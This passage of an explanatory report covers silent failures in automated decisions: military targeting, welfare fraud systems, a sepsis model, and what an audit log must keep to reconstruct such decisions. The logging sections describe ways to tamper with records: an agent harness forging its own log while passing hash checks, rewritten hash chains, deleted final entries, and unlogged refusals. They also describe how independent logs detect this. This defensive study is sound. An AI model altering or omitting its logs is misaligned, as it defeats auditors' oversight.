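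Stating uncertainty in numbers is more promising. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national-security professionals given numerical probabilities in descriptions of proposed operations were less willing to support risky action, and more willing to wait for further information, than those given verbal estimates. The report on the Chinese ship could have given the probability that the cargo was nuclear, noted that a chatbot had identified it, and linked to the manifest. No experiment has tested such a label on commanders in wartime, but it would at least have shown them what to check before they sent the aircraft.

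## Silent failures in welfare and health care

Courts, auditors and medical researchers have examined several civilian failures far more openly than any government has examined the Minab strike or the Chinese ship. In the welfare cases below, people usually learned of the mistake from an official letter. In the hospital case, the system's most dangerous mistake was failing to sound an alarm when it should have, and neither patients nor nurses could tell.

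### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases. The software compared what claimants had reported about their work and pay with employers' wage records. The two can differ for innocent reasons, such as an employer's typing error. The error arose when the agency let the software treat such a mismatch as deliberate fraud. Claimants also alleged in court that MiDAS spread a quarter's pay evenly over every week of the quarter. Someone who lost a job in February would then appear to be earning while drawing benefits in March.

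Nobody at the agency received a warning, because a finding of fraud was a normal output. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that no person had checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had followed automatically. A rise in fraud findings could also be mistaken for better enforcement at an agency short of money, which had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

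An initial state review found that 93 per cent of MiDAS fraud findings were wrong, but sources disagree about which findings that figure covers. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applies it to the more than 50,000 potential fraud cases that MiDAS had produced by August 2015. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies it only to findings that no human had reviewed, which fits the other figures better. The state had by then confirmed more than 20,000 false findings, which would be 93 per cent of about 22,000 cases, less than half of the total. Some claims dated from 2007, because the agency also ran the software on six years of old records, and claimants may not have kept payslips that long.

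Lawsuits and the state's review exposed the failure. Investigators had the results of appeals and the case files, which the agency could re-examine one by one. The state auditor found that appeals had confirmed fraud in only 8 per cent of cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) calls this a 92 per cent error rate, but innocent people may be more likely to appeal, so the figure may not hold for everyone accused.

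Compensation took almost nine years. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants were entitled to money, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. It covers only people whose pay or other assets the state seized on or after 9 March 2015, so only about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 people accused were listed as eligible, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The $20 million comes to about $2,500 per eligible person before lawyers' fees.

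Manual review has since returned, but with delays. State auditors found that by December 2022 the agency had closed 99.9 per cent of some 300,000 fraud referrals after a person had reviewed them. Yet it had made no payments on nearly 80 per cent of about 800,000 fraud investigations still open, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. A false flag could therefore still leave someone without income while they waited for a review.

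### Robodebt, a failure without machine learning

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". It took a person's annual income from the tax office and the earnings they had reported for each fortnight on benefit. It then divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. This division introduced the error, because the benefit depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

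Suppose a student earned A$13,000 from July to December, lost the job, and received benefits from January to June while truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads the income over the whole year, at A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the scheme calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student receives a bill for A$2,600 despite owing nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a constant wage, so a test on steady earners would have shown no fault.

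The letters asked recipients to explain the difference, and the averaged figure stood unless someone supplied better evidence. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how some people could not reply because of disability or distress. Their files sometimes carried markers of vulnerability that should have kept them out of the scheme, but these markers often "lapsed", which added a second silent error to the averaging.

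The department raised about A$1.73 billion in false debts against roughly 433,000 people and pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Australian Senate committee report that called for a royal commission. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The scheme ran from 2015 until November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income.

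For much of that time, the failure was silent only to the people who received the letters. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, and according to the Prime Minister's statement, ministers dismissed or ignored concerns from victims, public servants and legal experts for almost five years. The people in charge can thus learn of a failure that was silent at first and still continue it.

Litigation stopped the scheme, and a royal commission set up in 2022 traced how it had come about. Enough records survived to identify the affected debts, and in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), which calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration", Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia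 set aside the original compensation settlement because of the commission's evidence and approved a new one.

Recipients shared about A$112 million in 2022, and the new settlement adds A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the total debts the scheme raised. In September the government was preparing a law to exempt the payments from tax, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

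Robodebt applied a fixed rule that learned nothing from data, so the same figures always produced the same debt. Silent failure therefore does not require AI, only a plausible output, a hidden assumption and users who have no separate evidence. A simple rule does not guarantee early discovery either. The error lasted four years, although anyone with a recipient's payslips could have found it with a calculator. Simplicity does make errors easier to investigate afterwards, because an investigator can recalculate a Robodebt notice years later, while a model that keeps adjusting itself may no longer exist in the form that produced a disputed score.

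### The Dutch childcare-benefits risk model

The Dutch tax authorities used a self-adjusting model to score childcare benefit applications by the risk that they were inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The error entered through the nationality input, because the authorities treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The model then adapted to experience, which produced what Amnesty International called a "discriminatory loop" in *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

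In an invented example of such a loop, two groups each send in 1,000 applications, and 5 per cent of each group's applications contain mistakes. Officials check 400 applications from the first group and find 20 with mistakes, but they check only 100 from the second and find 5. A model trained on the number of mistakes found, without adjusting for the number of checks, will rate the first group as four times as risky, and officials will then check that group even more.

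A civil servant had to review each high-risk application by hand but received no information about why its score was high. The reviewer could not see that nationality had contributed to the score, so they had no particular reason to distrust it.

Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud and ordered to repay thousands of euros. Nobody has established how many of these parents the model selected, and the model did not set the penalties. BTW Media's summary of the 2024 parliamentary inquiry attributes the harsh consequences to political pressure for tougher enforcement and laws that left officials little discretion. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but it would not have made the repayment orders more lenient.

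The Dutch tax authorities should have deleted their data on dual nationality in January 2014, but they still held it for about 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*.

Two childcare businesses helped to expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A daycare centre in Almere realised that half of its parents had lost their subsidy and that almost all of these parents had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed that a tax official kept records about parents with dual nationality. Dutch News (2019) reported that both went to the regulator. The daycare centre could compare dozens of rejected claims, whereas an individual parent could see only their own. The regulator could then examine the authorities' files and count the nationalities stored in them. Parents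 who wanted to know the reason for a particular score had much less to work with, since even the reviewing official had not been given a reason.

The scandal brought down the government in 2021. The regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million over the benefits case and the finance ministry €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of 270,000 supposed fraud risks (Dutch News, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). Reform has been slower. In 2024 the regulator said that "very little has changed" in how agencies use such algorithms (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024), and in May 2026 a commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling (NL Times, 2026).

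### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that uses electronic records to score each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The error came from the model's training labels. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing practices vary, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains that the model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would notice sepsis, although they miss some cases. Its inputs also included orders for antibiotics, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the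 score by ordering them.

Nurses and doctors received no warning because a missed patient looks the same on the screen as a healthy one. Hospitals could have compared old scores with patients' later diagnoses, but they commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

Singh's team tested the sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), using data from 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan's university hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

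- The model missed 1,709 of these cases, so its sensitivity (the share of true cases that it caught) was 33 per cent.
- It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total. Only about 12 per cent of these alerts were right, which leaves more than 6,100 false alarms.
- It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. These are the patients whom an alert could have helped most.

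The researchers also calculated how often the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, and the Michigan team found 63 per cent. The gap comes from different definitions of sepsis and its onset, so Singh does not call Epic's analysis wrong. But hospitals buy the model to get warnings before their doctors have acted, and the Michigan definition tests whether it provides them.

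The investigators had unusually good records: time-stamped scores, treatment orders and patient charts. These let them discard every alert that came after a clinician had intervened. Nobody knows how many patients the model missed nationally, or how many of the 1,709 missed in this study were harmed, since doctors may have recognised and treated many of them without an alert.

The false alarms attracted attention earlier than the missed cases because nurses could see the alerts, whereas counting the missed cases required a study of the records. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

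The first version also did poorly in later tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer and colleagues, 2024) found that it was about as good as a random alert at ruling out sepsis in two county emergency departments. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version ranked patients correctly 82 to 92 per cent of the time, and the old one 65 to 84 per cent. When the threshold was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, roughly twice the share for the old one.

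These results leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan this removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases. If the excluded cases count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60 per cent.

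Results also depend on whether one counts patients or alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, the second version ranked hospital stays well (86 per cent) but individual scores only modestly (62 per cent), with about 24 false alerts for every true one. More than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version in August 2025, according to Epic figures reported by Wong, Currey and colleagues.

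### Britain's child-benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax office, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Families who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but HMRC often does not find out. In August 2025 it began large-scale checks of claimants against airline passenger data held by the Home Office, to find people who seemed to have left the country for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) is the fullest account of what followed.

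The data record an intention to travel, so someone who cancels a trip can appear to have left. They also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned, as did people from Northern Ireland who came back through the Republic and crossed the land border. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that one mother had a flight on record that she never checked in for, because she was in hospital with sepsis.

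HMRC knew the data were unreliable on their own. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked payroll records and ruled out anyone who was evidently still working in Britain. These staff were not available in time for the full rollout, and HMRC judged the payroll check too complicated for temporary workers, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. HMRC made this decision at a working-level meeting without a formal risk assessment, and no senior official was responsible for the whole operation.

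The search period also changed, which nobody had planned. The pilot had searched for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout searched the previous five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the only visible sign, the share of claimants with a match, was about the same as before. The longer period produced some absurd matches, such as claims for children born after the supposed departure.

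HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, made each decision to suspend payments. But without the payroll records, staff had little evidence beyond the match itself of where a family lived, so their approval added little protection.

HMRC suspended 23,794 child benefit claims. By April 2026 it had confirmed 38 per cent as ineligible, while 59 per cent (14,156 families) had turned out to be eligible or had passed the payroll check. An earlier report, The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, put the latter figure at more than 17,000. Both audited figures are uncertain. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had left the country. It also ends payments to people who do not reply, so those counted as ineligible may include families who never answered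 the letter.

The missing payroll check explains only some of the wrongful suspensions. When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check, that version cleared 5,327 families, or 38 per cent of those wrongly suspended. The other 8,829 would probably have lost their payments anyway. Signs of this problem had already appeared in the pilot, where 1,411 of the 3,656 families whose payments HMRC suspended (39 per cent) were eligible. HMRC regarded the pilot as a success because 61 per cent were ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other child-benefit checks.

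The rollout lasted about three months. Weekly calls from affected families rose from 132 in mid-September to 2,798 five weeks later, and members of Parliament and journalists took up the issue. HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October. It had kept far fewer records of the hardship caused than of the fraud detected. The auditors had outcomes for nearly every case, but HMRC could not tell them how long families had waited for their money, or how many had received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

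By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200, or about £63 each. The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee called the dropped checks a "costly error", and HMRC's head apologised, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. In a second rollout, which began in March, HMRC ran the payroll check first, used data on ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and gave people a month to reply before suspending payments. It started with 50 new cases a week, whereas the first rollout had reached more than 5,000. The Public Accounts Committee has opened its own inquiry.

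### How civilian and military failures come to light

| Case | Where the error entered | How long it ran | People affected | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Mismatched records counted as fraud | Nearly two years | More than 20,000 false findings confirmed by 2017 | Lawsuits and a state review |
| Robodebt | Annual income spread over fortnights | About four years | About 433,000 | Litigation, then a royal commission |
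| Dutch risk model | Nationality treated as a risk | At least four years | Tens of thousands accused, number due to the model unknown | Childcare businesses, journalists, a regulator |
| Epic, first version | Labels taken from bills and doctors' actions | Since 2018, still in use in 2025 | 1,709 missed cases at one hospital | Outside researchers |
| UK child benefit | Bookings read as journeys, payroll check moved | About three months | 14,156 families | Phone calls, politicians, journalists |

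In each of these cases, outsiders could obtain the system's records or collect many of its results. By contrast, the Minab label was wrong for about nine years, and the public learned of it only after the strike, from satellite images and anonymous officials. Much of this difference arises because people who receive a debt notice can sometimes appeal, and because an agency or hospital can find out later what was true more often than a military can.

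Appeals and complaints can fail to reveal a pattern of wrong decisions. In Michigan, appeals nearly always went against the agency, but many people missed the deadline because the notices were inadequate. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the department kept using it for everyone else. Dutch judges upheld the harsh repayment orders, which made wrong decisions look sound. In Britain, complaints about child benefit did not rise while thousands of families were phoning HMRC.

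Appeals can correct individual decisions, but they reveal a faulty system only if somebody groups the results by cause and has the power to stop the system. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 false notices, 50 people appeal and 45 win. Managers who divide 45 by 1,000 will conclude that more than 95 per cent of the notices were right. Rechecking a random sample that includes people who did not appeal avoids this mistake. At MiDAS's error rate of 93 per cent, rechecking 30 automatic findings would have uncovered about 28 false ones.

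The true outcome is also of little use if the system helps to produce it, as with HMRC's treatment of people who did not reply and the Dutch model's tendency to find mistakes where officials looked for them. Even the 2026 test of Epic's model counts only patients for whom doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it omits any case that everyone missed.

An error can persist even when the outcome a tool predicts is clear and recorded independently of the tool. The Dutch probation service adopted a tool called OxRec in 2018 to predict reoffending, according to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security (2026). New convictions are on record, yet the software contained swapped formulas that produced a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of recommendations, as a press release from the justice inspectorate on Privacy-Web explains. At 44,000 uses a year, that is about 11,000 wrong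 assessments. The service paused the tool only in February 2026, after the inspectors had examined it.

Both problems are harder for militaries, because the dead cannot appeal and a strike can destroy the evidence of what a building was. The errors that become public are therefore probably not typical. The school in Minab, the embassy in Belgrade and the medical facility in Afghanistan all had a known identity that outsiders could check. A man killed because he inherited a militant's phone has no such identity, and if the military records him as a militant, the strike will count as a success in its statistics.

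## What must be recorded to reconstruct a decision

After a wrongful strike or a false debt notice, an investigator has to find out how the recommendation arose and why nobody stopped it. They need to know what information the system had, when and from where it received each item, what it showed the reviewer, and what the reviewer did. They must also ask whether correcting one input would have changed the result. Nine months after the Minab strike, nobody has answered most of these questions in public. An adequate log would let someone who was not there answer them without relying on the memories of the people under investigation.

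### Data as it stood at the time

Many databases keep only the current value of each entry. Suppose an analyst hears about the strike on the warehouse and, the next day, changes the warehouse's label to "food wholesaler". An investigator who opens the database a week later finds the correct label and may conclude that the reviewer ignored it.

To avoid this, the database must keep every version of an entry, with the date the fact became true and the date the database received it. The corrected version might read "food wholesaler since June 2020, entered 13 May 2026". An investigator could then look up what the database held at 06:12 on 12 May 2026 and find "munitions depot". The gap between the two dates also helps assign blame, because a six-year delay suggests neglect in a way that an overnight delay does not.

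For each input, the log should record its source, when it was last checked and what the checker examined, which may have been only the coordinates. The log should also list the sources the software searched and those it could not reach. The 2019 note about the Minab school would not have appeared among the inputs, but a line reading "analysts' tool: not connected" would have given an investigator a place to look.

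The same data can lead to a different recommendation after a software update or a change of settings, so the log must identify the version of every model and program and keep the settings and prompts in full. According to an officer identified as B., the Israeli army lowered Lavender's threshold on days without enough targets. An auditor would therefore need each day's threshold to explain why a person was on the list. Intermediate scores and rejected alternatives are useful because they show how close the system came to a different recommendation.

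For the human part of the decision, the log must include the exact screen the reviewer saw, because a date stored in the database does not help a reviewer who was never shown it. The log must also include the time spent, the panels opened, and any edits or overrides. These entries can mislead, since a reviewer who leaves a file open while away from the desk will seem thorough. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that even a complete record of an approval does not show what the approver understood.

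### A sample record

The table gives an invented record for the warehouse.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | R-0412, created 12 May 2026 at 06:12:40, rank 4 of 312 |
| Database entry used | Site 7731, version 3, "munitions depot" |
| History of that entry | Function last checked 9 March 2019, from one satellite image; coordinates edited 2 February 2025 |
| Other inputs | Satellite image taken 11 May at 09:31, with a stored copy and its source |
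| Sources searched | Target database and image archive searched; business directories not searched; analysts' notes not connected |
| Software | Image model 4.2, ranking program 2.9, with copies of the settings and prompts |
| Intermediate scores | Similarity to a depot 0.94; total 78.2 points, where 70 puts a site on the list |
| Rejected alternative | Similarity to a commercial warehouse 0.91, not displayed |
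| Screen shown | Saved image with coordinates, photograph, "munitions depot" and "94 per cent"; no date of last check |
| Reviewer's actions | Opened 06:40:05, approved 06:40:31; did not open the source panel; no edits |

An investigator could see from this record that nobody had checked the site's function for seven years, and that the 2025 edit changed only the coordinates. The image model scored the building almost as high for a commercial warehouse as for a depot, but the screen displayed only the higher score. The reviewer approved the site in 26 seconds without opening the panel containing the date. The inquiry would therefore have to look at the database's owner and the screen's designers as well as the reviewer.

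*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record for every action of an AI agent. Its eight fields cover the proposed action, the policy check, the human approval, what ran, its effects, the sources used, the software versions and any delegation from another agent. The approval field includes the prompt the person saw. Separate fields also make a long log easier to search. In a test on artificial data, all the results of a field query for blocked or checked actions were relevant, compared with about one in 77 for a plain text search.

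### How tamper-evident logs work

An organisation under investigation may have a motive to change its log. A tamper-evident log does not prevent changes but makes them detectable. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and any change to the file gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a string under SHA-256, the function that most of the designs below use. With shortened, invented hashes, the method works as follows:

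1. The software writes entry 1, which contains the label "munitions depot", and calculates its hash, 7c1e.
2. It writes entry 2, the ranking, and includes 7c1e in the text. The hash of entry 2, b204, therefore depends on entry 1 as well.
3. It writes entry 3, the approval, and includes b204. Every later entry continues the chain in the same way.
4. Someone later changes the label in entry 1 to "unverified". The hash of entry 1 is now 91fa, which no longer matches the 7c1e in entry 2.
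5. An operator who controls the whole log can hide the mismatch by recalculating all the later hashes. To prevent this, the software regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party, who stores it with the date. A rewritten chain will not contain that hash.

The outside party needs only the hash, not the log's contents. If it receives a hash every hour, the operator can still rewrite up to an hour of entries unnoticed. Entries at the end of a log are also easy to remove. In *PALA-1*, Sparysh and Verteletskyi (2026) removed the last of 12 entries from a test log, and the remaining chain passed every internal check. Only a comparison with a separately stored copy of the latest hash revealed the missing entry.

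### False and missing entries

A hash chain cannot establish that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. If the label "munitions depot" was wrong when it was recorded, the chain would preserve the error.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the programs that run AI agents and write their logs. They made one program falsify its own log in 28 runs, leaving out a model's reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The program's hash chain passed verification all 28 times. Logs can also have gaps without any intent to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding program, refused requests by the model and recorded neither the requests nor the refusals.

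Careful reading often fails to reveal that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each. The AI reader that best distinguished these from the originals flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the originals.

A second log from a separate program worked much better. It recorded all traffic between the agent's program and the model, and every process that started on the computer. Using rules fixed beforehand, the researchers compared the two logs and detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. They also examined 16 systems for building agents, and none kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the system itself.

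In a targeting pipeline, the database server could log each entry it sends, and the reviewer's workstation could log each screen it displays. If a planner then deleted an entry from the main log, that log would no longer match the other two. Comparing the logs can expose a forged or missing record, but not a stale database entry, because all three would contain the same false label. Auditors need evidence about the building itself to find that error.

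Separate logs can also settle disputes about whether people followed a procedure. Zhao proposes that, before anyone opens the records, both sides agree on the exact rule, the period, the records that would settle the dispute and who writes them. The Israeli military's directives, for example, require analysts to verify each target independently. If that means consulting the raw intelligence, investigators could compare the list of approved targets with the access log of the server that stores it. Confirming that analysts always complied would require a matching access for every target, and if the log is complete, a single target without one would disprove the claim. If part of the log is missing, the correct finding for the targets it would have covered is "undecidable", because a gap in the records doesn't prove a violation.

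### Replay and counterfactual tests

Replay means rerunning a past decision with the data and software versions used at the time. If the replay reproduces the original recommendation, the investigator can correct one input and see whether the result changes.

Suppose the ranking program adds points for each site and lists those with at least 70. A military label is worth 50 points. Similarity to a depot is worth up to 30, so the warehouse's similarity score of 0.94 adds 28.2, for a total of 78.2. With the correct label, the total falls to 28.2 and the site drops off the list. If the investigator keeps the false label but replaces the poor photograph with a clearer one that scores 0.80, the total is 74 and the site stays on the list. The decisive error was therefore the false label.

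Testing inputs one at a time fails when either of two errors is enough to produce the result. Suppose an analyst had also assigned an intercepted radio message to the wrong building, and such a message adds 50 points.

| Correction | Total points | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.2 | Yes |
| Label only | 78.2 | Yes |
| Radio message only | 78.2 | Yes |
| Both | 28.2 | No |

If either of two errors is enough to keep a site on the list, correcting only one leaves the site there. An investigator who tests the errors one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that both are harmless. Testing combinations avoids this mistake, but ten suspect inputs have 1,023 possible combinations.

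Language models can also give different outputs for the same input, and fixing the random settings may not prevent this. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, note that a server processing several requests at once can round numbers slightly differently, so they run each replay on an otherwise idle machine. An investigator who can't control the server has to repeat the test many times and compare output frequencies.

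Suppose the pipeline lists the warehouse in 160 of 200 replays with the false label and in 20 of 200 with the correct one. The false label then raises the chance of listing from about 10 to about 80 per cent. An auditor cannot be certain what would have happened with the correct label in the run that led to the strike. But of every 100 runs, about 80 would list the site with the false label and only about 10 with the correct one, so at least about 70 of those 80 listings depended on the error. The probability that the error was decisive in the actual run is therefore at least about 87 per cent.

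Replaying a recommendation also requires the model version that produced it. The Pentagon has replaced Claude in Maven, so an investigator could replay Claude's part in a February strike only if someone had kept the version used then. Investigators cannot replay the human review, because the reviewer now knows how the case ended. They can show the saved screen to other reviewers, mixed with ordinary files, and count how many approve it. This measures how misleading the screen was, but not what the original reviewer would have done.

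### The AUDITA system

AUDITA (Du and Chen, August 2026) combines tamper-evident logs with replay to divide responsibility among groups of AI agents, robots and people. Each participant signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on, and the system seals all the messages in a hashed record.

After an accident, AUDITA discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of remaining actions whose removal would have prevented the harm, and confirms the finding by replay. An omission, such as a stop command that a supervisor should have sent, counts as an action. The degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the total number of actions in the set and any others that the test must hold fixed. A single decisive error scores 1. If two errors were each sufficient, as with the label and the radio message, each scores ½. These scores need not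 add up to 1, so they are not shares of the blame. AUDITA separately checks whether each participant broke a duty. A participant is found culpable only if it both broke a duty and helped cause the harm.

In one test, Du and Chen introduced faults while groups of language models solved school mathematics problems. They measured how far each method's scores were from the true ones, with 0 as a perfect match. A common approach, having a language model read the log and name a culprit, had an error of 0.589. AUDITA's error was 0.170 with access to the correct answers and 0.159 without it, compared with 0.223 for the best competing method. In 138 of 145 failures, the agent that made the mistake shared responsibility with the agent that should have caught it, so naming one culprit would have been wrong. The Minab strike may have the same structure, with a false label and a missing check.

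AUDITA made no errors on simulated robot accidents modelled on public accident reports, and it found no one responsible in the 300 accidents where nobody was. In those same accidents, the language models always named someone, even when the instructions offered "none" as an answer. An inquiry that asks a chatbot to work out from a log who was responsible therefore risks accusing an innocent person.

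The comparison favours AUDITA because the true scores use the same definition of responsibility as the system. AUDITA's error on the mathematics problems rose to 0.408 without its information about duties. Changing the standard of duty while keeping the facts the same reversed the finding of culpability in about 70 per cent of cases, so an investigator has to state and defend the standard. All the evidence comes from simulations. A reduced version of AUDITA named the responsible agent in 41 per cent of 184 existing logs that nobody could replay, compared with 41 to 51 per cent for the language models.

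The method also slows down as cases grow, because computing time doubles with each additional suspect action. It can analyze about eight actions in one second. If the doubling continued, 20 would take about an hour and 30 about seven weeks. An inquiry could wait an hour, but for a large pipeline it would first have to narrow down the list of suspect actions. AUDITA also misses anything outside the record, such as a telephone call in which two officers agree on a target.

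### Draft standards for AI-agent audit trails

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, hosts several competing drafts on audit trails. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless somebody renews it. Most of the drafts below are individual proposals without formal standing.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) sets out the most detailed format for individual entries. Each entry has 12 required fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the action, its outcome and the hash of the previous entry. The system must write the entry before it blocks an action or refers it to a person, because a later entry could not prove that the check came first. For agents with higher levels of verified identity, a separate component should write the log.

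This format would leave many of an investigator's questions unanswered. To protect privacy, it allows the log to contain hashes of inputs and outputs but not the raw data. A hash can confirm that a file is the one the system used, but nobody can recover the file from it. Unless the operator had kept the originals elsewhere, an investigator would have the hash of the words "munitions depot" but not the words. Recording which language model was used is optional, and the log keeps at most a hash of what a human reviewer received.

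Another draft, which an IETF working group has adopted, covers agents' identity and permissions. As Zhao explains, its minimum log contains the requested action without details such as the recipient of an email. A similar targeting log would record that someone requested a strike, but not the coordinates. The draft usefully requires authorisation to come from a separate server, so clicking "confirm" in an agent's own window does not by itself authorise an action.

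Several other drafts separate the agent from the writer of its log. Under the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own history. An IETF draft on evidence records calls for omissions to be detectable and for checks that don't need the operator's cooperation. Another IETF draft, on audit architecture, would link each action to the user's intention, the delegation and the authorisation behind it. These aims fit the results of Dai and colleagues, but the drafts are not evidence that anyone has met the requirements.

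International standards bodies are working on a more general document, ISO/IEC 24970, which Zhao reports had reached its final draft by September 2026. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier draft that covers routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. But most of what that draft lists for each log entry concerns errors: codes, messages, severity, retries and recovery steps. A silent failure produces no error code. The final text may require more, but a system that followed the draft's list could record the warehouse recommendation as a routine event, with a time and a user's name but without the age of the label.

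### The comparison with flight recorders

Advocates of better logs often compare them to an airliner's "black boxes". One recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and control movements, and the other stores sound from the cockpit. Together they cover both the machine and the people, as an adequate decision log should. Both record continuously, so nobody has to decide in advance which flight will matter.

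The comparison with a flight recorder is weaker in two other respects. A flight recorder stores measurements from the aircraft's instruments, but no sensor in the targeting pipeline measures whether a building is a depot, so the log stores a description that somebody may have written years earlier. Investigators also take possession of flight recorders after a crash, whereas the operator of an AI system normally keeps its log. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), even an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes, requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it.

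Unlike a crash, a silent failure may go unnoticed for years, so decision logs need to last much longer than cockpit recordings. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit recorder overwrote its two-hour recording because nobody switched it off in time. Sharif recommends keeping decision logs for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others, but Robodebt ran for about four years and the Minab label was wrong for about nine. The history of a database entry should be kept for at least as long as anyone can use the entry.

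### Cost, delay, secrecy and privacy

Storage space is rarely a good reason not to keep a decision log. If each recommendation's record takes 5 megabytes, including images, then ten recommendations for each of the 13,000 strikes on Iran would take 650 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Continuous drone video needs far more space, though the operator could keep one copy and refer to it from each record. A second log for checking the first also adds to the total. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the second log had to be slightly larger than the first, and their actual version was almost three times as large.

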